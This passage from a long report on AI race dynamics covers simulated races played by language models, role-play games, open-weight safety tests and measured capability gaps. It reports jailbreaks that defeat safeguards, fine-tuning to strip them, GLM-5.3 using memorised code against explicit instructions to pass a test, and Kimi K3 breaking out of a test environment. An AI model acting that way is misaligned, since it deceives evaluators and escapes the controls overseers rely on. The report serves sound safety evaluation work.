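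The experiment did not test the effects of centralisation or openness, because there were always two players and each could see the other's past choices, progress and risk.

### Language models in the same race

Companies that use AI models in their research may come to ask them for strategic advice. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran seven language models through the same two-player race, each playing against itself. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The OpenAI and Google models are smaller versions built for speed and low cost. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of their work.

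In the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models. The models also differed in how they responded to risk. The following table gives the share of Unsafe choices at each level of maximum risk, rounded to the nearest percentage point. The figures for people start from the second round.

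| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 reacted most sharply, choosing Unsafe almost every time at 10 percent and almost never at 90 percent.

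A model can match people's average without behaving like them. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about as often as people did, but its choices were largely unaffected by its rival's last move. In a statistical analysis of what best predicted the next choice, that move had 48 percent of the predictive weight for people and 7 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. It had 51 percent for Claude Sonnet 5, although that model took far fewer risks than people did.

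People's strategies also varied more. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found human games in all of them, whereas nearly all of the two Claude models' games fitted just two, in which both sides began with Safe choices. Some of this difference comes from the design, because the human data cover 340 people playing strangers, while each model's 60 records come from that model playing itself.

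Some human managers will hold back while others hurry, but if many companies took advice from the same model, they might all hurry at once. As with mistaken releases, sharing the same judgement would make their errors coincide. A company could also change how much risk it takes just by switching to another supplier's model.

The wording of the instructions had an even larger effect. In a separate test, Pham and colleagues described the executive running each company as having one of six attitudes to risk. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. This can't be compared directly with the gambles that people picked, because an instruction isn't a personal disposition. But it suggests that whoever writes the instructions could largely determine the advice.

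It is also unclear how well the seven models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, its share of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. The seven models may understand the game much better, but the researchers did not run these checks on them.

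Two of the language models also raced in larger groups. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano 84, 87 and 84 percent. Neither rate rises steadily with the number of companies. Pham and colleagues do not treat this as a test of group size, because adding companies also changed the points per round and lengthened the instructions, and they ran only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size. The results therefore neither support nor contradict the finding of several formal models that more developers make a race more dangerous.

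### Role-playing games

In *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game that researchers at Cambridge and Oxford began developing in the late 2010s, players can negotiate, spy and change the rules, which they can't do in these simulated races. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019) drew lessons from the game's first 30 sessions. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) described what three facilitators observed in 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024.

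Most games had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing the governments of the United States and China and two playing technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years. A team chooses up to two policies, divides its research effort between capability and safety, and can keep its decisions secret. The game usually builds towards an AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did. When a team deploys such an AI, a dice roll usually decides whether it is safe. In at least ten games, most of the players worked in AI development or governance, and four games were for groups from AI companies.

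Company teams usually raced. They urged governments to take safety seriously while neglecting it themselves, and often tried to catch up on safety research just before deployment. In almost every game, the facilitator offered the deploying team a chance to delay for safety reasons, and no team took it. Several teams often finished on the same turn, so one unsafe AI could ruin the outcome for all of them.

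Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events, and it often erased a lead near the end of a game. In quite a few games, the trailing side attacked the leader to prevent deployment, as Katzke and Futerman argue a threatened state might. In about a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories by force, which slowed AI development without stopping it.

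Few games produced an agreement to slow down or to develop the technology jointly. When one did, the facilitator could privately ask each party whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with a large research capacity chose to cheat. Agreements that players rushed to draft near the end of a game tended to collapse into cyber or military conflict.

Cooperation worked best when the players recognised the danger early, built trust over many simulated years and then agreed on a treaty with strict verification. Pausing before the most advanced AI to check that it would be safe also often led to better results. Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to see it as critical, too, that the winner promise to let other countries keep their own governments and values, whether democratic or not. Without this promise, the side that was behind could see defeat as the end of its independence and had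 a reason to attack. In almost every game, somebody took on the role of promoting safety, but this wasn't enough without coordination.

These 43 games are much weaker evidence than 43 controlled experiments would be. The facilitators helped to design the game, ruled on what happened in it and then wrote the paper, partly from memory because they had completed record forms for only 17 of the games. The rules also built in some of the recurring outcomes. For example, governments usually fell behind, but the designers had set up the game so that companies would outpace any government that didn't act early. The players were often already interested in AI risk, and most came from Europe or the United States, so games in which "China" behaved responsibly are little evidence of how the Chinese government would act. The games are more useful for finding possibilities that planners have missed, such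 as a late theft that undoes years of careful work, than for estimating how likely those possibilities are.

### Shared research and state control in the games

When teams made all their research public, the companies almost always raced to advance their technology as fast as possible. In Gan's model, complete publication ends the race. In the game, unlike the model, a team could return to secret research on any turn and still gained from being the first to deploy. Real developers have the same options, so the game is more realistic in this respect. But the facilitators did not compare these games with similar games in which research stayed private, so their observation doesn't establish that publication made the racing worse.

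Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that players had the best chance of a good ending when they nationalised companies, especially alongside an international agreement, because this solved much of the coordination problem. Nationalisation was usually easier for China than for the United States, partly because the facilitators made American attempts pass extra tests that represented opposition in Congress or the courts. American players more often settled for a partnership in which the companies kept the final decision about deployment. Only a few games combined nationalisation with an international agreement, and even then deception could undo the agreement.

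The game is better suited to showing the benefits of a single project than its dangers. No team played a legislature, a court or the public, so no player was assigned to resist a government that used AI to escape checks on its power. Players also often rejected the idea that one company could become rich enough to control the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suspect that this was partly a failure of imagination, and point to the power of the East India Company in the eighteenth century.

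## Tests of whether open weights can be released safely

The simulated races ended when somebody won, so they could not show what people do with a model after its release. Researchers can test part of this by using a model's weights to try to defeat its safeguards, then measuring how much harmful help it gives. The tests need to come before release because a developer cannot monitor, correct or withdraw downloaded copies. Any protection has to be in the weights from the start, but users can train away the usual safeguards.

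### Teaching a model to refuse or keeping it ignorant

Developers usually add safeguards after pre-training, by teaching the model to decline harmful requests. If the pre-training text covered dangerous subjects, the model still has that knowledge and has only learned not to share it. Developers can instead remove the dangerous material before pre-training. Anyone who wanted the resulting model's help with a weapon would first have to teach it the subject, which should be harder than making a knowledgeable model willing to answer.

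*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea in biology. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Oxford, trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). One model was trained on all of the text and the others on filtered versions. A list of technical terms flagged about 8 percent of the documents in the main training text, and the strictest filter deleted all of those documents. In the last phase of training, a milder filter used a second program to classify the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

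The researchers tested the models with multiple-choice questions on biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. They set aside questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the full set. When the models had to rate each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of common sense, reading and 53 subjects outside biology.

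The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the models on text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustment to the weights) and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers had added to finished models, had failed within several hundred steps at most. Filtering also survived further training on harmless text, which quickly disabled circuit breaking, the best of the older methods. Companies often adapt open models to their own data and could accidentally destroy a safeguard in the process.

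Filtering did not stop models from using information supplied by the user, such as a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question. Circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of harmful material, helped here, so the two methods work best together. But no combination withstood every attack tested. O'Brien and colleagues observe that somebody who can find the necessary text can also read it without a model. That is less reassuring if the model can find and combine many papers that its user wouldn't understand.

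The team also added false biology to the training text, hoping that a misinformed model would be even harder to retrain. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the models' scores on the questions it was supposed to make them fail.

The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not a lot. Anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good data, because the dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to make, and real weapons knowledge would be harder to collect. Nobody has measured how much the difficulty of getting data would slow an attacker.

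### A worst-case test before release

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, in August 2025, developers had usually tested how often the released version of an open model refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how OpenAI made gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity before releasing it. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

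OpenAI compared the altered gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three open Chinese models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It had already judged that o3 fell short of its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and trailed it on the rest. It was usually the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran further tests and found it about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model. In cybersecurity, the altered gpt-oss did not surpass o3 on any test, and neither model could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

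Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing OpenAI's model would add little to the risk from models already available, and this contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI had an interest in that conclusion, but the team did not alter the Chinese models in the same way, so it probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them and overstated the risk OpenAI's model would add. In other ways the tests may have understated that risk, because a real attacker might have better data or tools, and might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

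The paper also contains a less encouraging result on filtering. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training, but the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a similarly capable model trained without that cut. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the findings of O'Brien and colleagues, because they removed nearly everything their filter flagged, whereas a model may still learn most of what a large collection contains from half of it. Their models were also much weaker, so it is unclear how thorough a filter would have to be for a model like gpt-oss.

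Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute risk too, because the small risks of successive releases can add up.

### What government testers found in Chinese models

The strongest open-weight models of 2026 came from China. Two government institutes tested several of them: UK AISI and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, when CAISI phrased harmful requests using publicly known tricks in 2025, DeepSeek's models complied 95 to 100 percent of the time and American models 5 to 12 percent.

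A newer Chinese model did better when a request was openly malicious. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Beijing company's model refused most of 30 such requests, even when they were worded to trick it. But it never refused in ten tasks that required it to build a working attack on a piece of software. Those tasks had no stated malicious purpose, and defenders do similar work to test their own systems, so a safeguard that relies on recognising bad intentions has little evidence to use. GLM-5.2 also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models.

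CAISI regards these results as a lower bound on misuse because its testers only wrote prompts and did not modify the model. This kind of test covers most of what a customer can do with a hosted model, but for an open model it is most informative about careless or unskilled users.

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shortly before the company was due to publish its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards didn't stop the model from attempting offensive tasks. In a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, the model completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies to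 small, badly protected systems.

### The dispute over GLM-5.3

In August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further testing because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A Beijing-based governance researcher told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese developer had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Z.ai also trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests and monitor its work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs the model independently can leave out the other protections.

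In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking ability. A month later the security company Irregular reported its own tests, which The Straits Times described in *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.

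| Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete attacks on a browser component | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic: taking full control of a program | 4% of tasks | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Anthropic: simple techniques for getting past safeguards | Worked 64–100% of the time | Safeguarded Claude models: did not work |
| Irregular: multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a different set |

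The gaps between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview in the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 was well behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, though the scenarios differed. CAISI had called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks before Anthropic published anything, so Anthropic is not the only source for the claim that the model is powerful.

Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models and would benefit if customers or governments turned against open ones. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out this interest and notes that the company was considering a stock market listing. It adds that Anthropic's finding is less surprising because versions of open models without safeguards are already common, and that running GLM-5.3 takes an enormous amount of computing power. Without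 special techniques, GLM-5.3 refused about as often as Anthropic's own models. Companies that favour open models have interests too. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) names Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, as the leading advocate of more open American models, and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

These objections mostly concern how to interpret the results. The cost of computing would deter a petty criminal more than an organised group, and it is lower for the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the smaller model combined two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention. The comparison with Mythos Preview shows how capable GLM-5.3 is, but the risk added by releasing it depends on what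 else people could download. Kimi K3 and a recent DeepSeek model scored zero on Anthropic's test of whether a model can take control of a program, so GLM-5.3 did add to the capabilities available.

Defenders gained the same ability, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge. Hugging Face's staff had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate an attack when hosted models refused to help. The report on GLM-5.3 therefore shows that attackers gained a tool, but not that they gained more than defenders did. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, judged that the model's release lent credibility to both sides of the debate.

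The security company CrowdStrike found that hackers had used an open DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries, according to Ding and Anderson's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. This finding alone doesn't show how many of those attacks would have failed without the model.

### Safety research that needs the weights

Open weights also let outsiders find out which safeguards work. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered to remove toxic and other harmful content, and then released. The filtered models were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour than the unfiltered ones. Together with the success of filtering in biology, this suggested that removing a few documents can keep a model from learning precise facts, but not from becoming rude or willing to help with crime. Those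 traits don't depend on particular facts, and a model may pick them up from almost any text.

The researchers could not have done this through a chat window, because they had to retrain the models and intervene in their internal processing. They released their own models so that others could look for weaknesses they had missed.

Open weights also make testers less dependent on a developer's cooperation. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. Kimi K3's weights were not yet public when it was tested. The hosting arrangements limited the two institutes to some of their tests, and they had to estimate the model's overall cyber ability from a single benchmark.

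Developers can provide this access without releasing weights publicly. Both institutes tested American closed models with some safeguards switched off, which members of the public can't do. A developer could also lend its weights to selected researchers under secure conditions, but it might not select its critics. The case for public weights is strongest for small models, such as those in *Deep Ignorance*. Researchers learned a good deal from these, and they were too weak to add much danger. The case is weaker for the most capable models, unless their safeguards fail in ways that smaller models don't reveal.

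### More capable models

Nobody has shown that data filtering protects a frontier model. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering on small models that could answer questions but not carry out projects. A stronger model might work out the missing facts from ordinary science, or look them up and understand them.

Filtering may also work better against some dangers than others. Knowledge about making a pathogen more dangerous comes from a fairly small set of documents, whereas breaking into software draws on the same skills as writing it. A developer that filtered out everything useful to a hacker might therefore end up with a model that is poor at programming. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* reports that Moonshot removed dangerous cyber material and still produced a model only a few points below Anthropic's Mythos 5 on a key benchmark.

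Tests become harder to interpret as models improve. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in public code. In about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too. Such a test can overstate a model's ability to find new flaws, although Anthropic's researchers did find previously unknown ones with GLM-5.3's help. The model also repeatedly used remembered code when Irregular explicitly forbade it, which a test that only marks answers right or wrong would have missed. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) similarly warned that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in how Chinese models behave.

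Most of these tests measure misuse and provide little evidence about loss of control. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a UK AISI test environment, though it didn't try to attack other organisations' websites. If a hosted model did this, its developer could stop it everywhere, whereas an open model would keep running wherever people had installed it.

Many models are released without any published safety tests. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* (2026) cites an analysis of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies, which found published safety results for only 3.6 percent. It also describes a new DeepSeek policy under which the company may withhold the weights of a model at or beyond the frontier in a dangerous field, unless its analysis documents a margin of safety. Current tests cannot establish that margin, because each gives only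 a lower bound on what an attacker could get out of a model. A margin of safety requires an upper bound that covers what attackers could achieve with better methods years after the release.

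## Measurements of leads, gaps and concentration

When competitors are close behind, a developer gains less time by withholding a model's weights and can pause only briefly without losing its lead. Researchers have estimated how long open models take to catch up and how long leads last. Most of these estimates rely on benchmark scores, which are an imperfect guide to what a model can do in practice.

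### How far open models trail closed ones

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones on this index by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026.

For each day in the period, Epoch AI finds the best open model available by then. It then finds the last date on which the leading model at the time was no better than that open model. The gap for the day is the time between that date and the day itself.

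For example, Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, with a score of 151.6. The frontier had passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro with a score of 153.5. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its first day. If no better open model had appeared, the gap would have grown to more than six months by 28 May, the end of the period. The gap grows by a day every day and drops when someone releases a better open model.

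The four-month average comes from a lenient test. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch AI recalculates them many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up if the model beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the closed model's, the average gap is six months. The average difference in score was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points is about seven months of progress, so four months is the low end of what these data support.

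UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, directly compared open and closed models on the same 70 cybersecurity tasks. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years' experience, and each model had five attempts at every task. The open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the closed model Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than separate tasks.

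The gap can depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the separate tasks, but in the network attack it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cybersecurity even when it was new. Long attacks require a model to keep to a plan as well as to know the techniques, and UK AISI could not tell which of these limited the models.

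AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* give further estimates:

| Source and date | What the tests covered | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General abilities | 3 months |
| AISI, December 2025 | General abilities, from other organisations' data | 4–8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General abilities | 4 months (6 by the stricter test) |
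| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months (6–10 for most of 2025) |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The table shows no clear trend. UK AISI's gap narrowed between 2025 and 2026 while Epoch AI's general gap widened slightly, and the two organisations' cybersecurity figures come from different tests.

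### What benchmark gaps miss

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI says there is evidence that open models do worse on private ones, whose questions the developers have not seen. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that applied to Epoch AI's average gap, it would grow from four months to nearly eight. But the private results may exaggerate the gap, because testers often keep their questions secret by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may not run them as well as the original developer does.

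Epoch AI can score only models with enough public benchmark results. Companies sometimes keep their best models private, so the true frontier may be further ahead than Epoch's index shows.

Other evidence suggests that the remaining gap matters less in ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the same coding tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. Open models are also cheaper. At advertised prices, one full attempt at UK AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Anthropic's. The extra attempts would help with steps the model sometimes gets right, but not with steps it can't do at all.

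All of these gaps measure how long ago a closed model reached the level that open models have now, not how long open models will take to reach today's frontier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from another index, on which GLM-5.2 scored 51 and matched a closed model only 3.4 months older. The closed frontier had reached 60 by then, and the 3.4-month gap is little guide to how long the other nine points will take. UK AISI similarly warns that its result does not predict whether open models will soon match the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

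### How long a lead lasts

GPT-4 led Epoch AI's index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead between then and June 2026. According to Epoch AI, these models led for a median of about seven weeks, and OpenAI's o1 led the longest, at 98 days.

Suppose a company has a model ready that would take first place, and a rival will release a better one in seven weeks. If the company tests for two more weeks, it still leads for five. If it waits twelve months, it never leads with that model, and at the median rate about seven other models will have led in the meantime. The frontier will have risen by about 14 points, one and a half times the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, released eight months apart.

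This comparison exaggerates how quickly companies lose the lead, because Epoch AI counts models rather than companies. OpenAI held first place for 194 days with o1-mini and then o1, and led again from April to October 2025 with o3, o3-pro and GPT-5, although no single model stayed ahead for six months.

Even a small difference in scores also counts as a change of leader. Between two editions of the index in mid-2026, GPT-5.5 Pro's score rose from 159.4 to 161.3, mostly because Epoch AI had added data and recalculated. At 14 points a year, that rise equals seven weeks of progress, the same as the median time at the top. The scores are therefore too imprecise to distinguish a two-week lead from a two-month lead.

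The example also equates a delayed release with a pause in research. A company that keeps training during the twelve months could release a much better model afterwards. A company that loses first place may also still be close behind, and it loses less if customers don't switch immediately.

### How many developers are near the frontier

Epoch AI's scores also show how close together the leading developers are. The table below lists selected developers' best-scoring models in the May 2026 edition. The last column converts the difference in points into time, at a rate of 14 points a year.

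| Developer | Model | Score | Approximate distance from the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2 months |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3 months |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4 months |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7 months |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (preview) | 150.2 | 8 months |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 8 months |

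At least four American companies were therefore within about four months of one another, and the uncertainty ranges of their scores overlap. Anthropic may have been closer to the front than the table suggests, since it had already given selected defenders the more capable Mythos Preview. No company in this group had an eight-month lead like that of developer A in the earlier example.

The lead between countries has been longer. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Among open models, however, Chinese models lead. Two of them, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, each scored about ten points higher than gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025. An American restriction on open weights would leave these stronger Chinese models available.

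Computing power is distributed more unequally than capability. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing power to train GPT-5 as Moonshot AI used for Kimi K2.5, and that xAI used about 86 times as much for Grok 4. The estimates for the two American models are speculative because the companies have not published their figures. Yet Kimi K2.5 came out less than seven months after Grok 4 and scored slightly higher, 148.2 against 147.4.

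A company with far more computing power may therefore reach a given level first without keeping others from reaching it soon afterwards. If so, the rising cost of training would not by itself reduce the field to one or two developers, as long as the others accept being behind. However, these estimates cover single training runs, not all the chips a company controls. Developers also need chips for experiments and for serving customers, and a company with many chips can try more ideas before it commits to a large run.

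### What leaks through hosted access

Followers could save computing power by using better methods, reading published findings or copying from the leaders' models. One way to copy is distillation, in which a developer sends a large number of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer needs an account but not the stronger model's weights, so a company can prevent distillation by keeping its model entirely internal, but not by keeping only the weights private.

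In February 2026, Anthropic publicly alleged that competitors had distilled its models, a claim it has a commercial interest in having people believe. Even if the allegations are accurate, the number of answers a competitor collected would not show how many months it saved. To measure that, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the copied answers.

Distillation should help most with skills that the stronger model displays freely. The British and American institutes that tested Kimi K3 found it well behind the leading American models at building software exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. If a hosted model usually refuses to write exploits, its answers contain few examples to learn from. That could make the gap wider for dangerous skills than for general ones, and safeguards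 on hosted models would slow competitors as well as criminals. This remains a hypothesis, because Moonshot AI also removed dangerous cyber material from its training data, which could explain the weakness too.

Developers can try to detect and hinder distillation, which was the purpose of the Anthropic policy that Konwinski criticised, but doing so may harm honest users.

### How far internal models are ahead of public ones

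Outsiders rarely see the models that a company keeps for itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an exception. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do. Its researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's benchmark scores, training records and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

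Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The newest, called Model 4, scored 178.6 on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, according to 新智元's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese news report. The public models Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 scored 174.5 and 172.5. Epoch AI's rate of 14 points a year can't be used to convert these gaps into months, because Epoch AI's index and Anthropic's use different scales.

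METR's main finding is that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, although other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

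Lorica notes that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, which may not represent harder research. Employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. That is far more than the increase in measured progress, so either they overestimate the help or something else limits how fast the models improve.

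Public models alone would have given a weaker signal. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Someone looking only at released models could have seen a single jump with the Mythos models and no lasting change of pace.

Other researchers can't fully check these results, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company told METR that it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify, but argued, plausibly, that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

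The delay between internal use and outside review also matters. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. By then, Anthropic had trained at least two more models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that even public models are becoming harder to measure, so access alone may not solve the problem.

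### How much time withholding or slowing can buy

In cybersecurity, closed developers have recently been four to seven months ahead of open ones, which is roughly how long defenders have to prepare. For example, UK AISI saw Mythos Preview's jump in ability in April 2026, and by late September Anthropic's own tests had found GLM-5.3 nearly as good at two kinds of attack. If defenders finish their work at the rate Commey assumed for illustration, 57 percent are ready after four months and 77 percent after seven.

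Withholding weights for much longer than seven months would probably do little more to hold back capable attackers. People without large computers have to wait longer, but perhaps not much longer, because Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

Defenders can also lose part of their head start by publishing fixes before users receive them. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users. A long head start is worth less if attackers can use every published fix to find the flaw it repairs.

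A single company can pause for two weeks much more easily than for several months. American companies could pause for longer if they acted together. A joint pause of four months would have used up the whole American lead over China at its narrowest, but less than a third of it at its widest. It would use up even less if Chinese developers rely on American outputs and findings, because they would then slow down too. A twelve-month pause would be longer than the average lead, so it would be much safer if China took part.

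If Anthropic's pace has doubled, two weeks of research now produce about as much progress as four weeks did in mid-2025. To return to its earlier average pace, the company would have to stop capability research for about half of every year.

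## Historical comparisons

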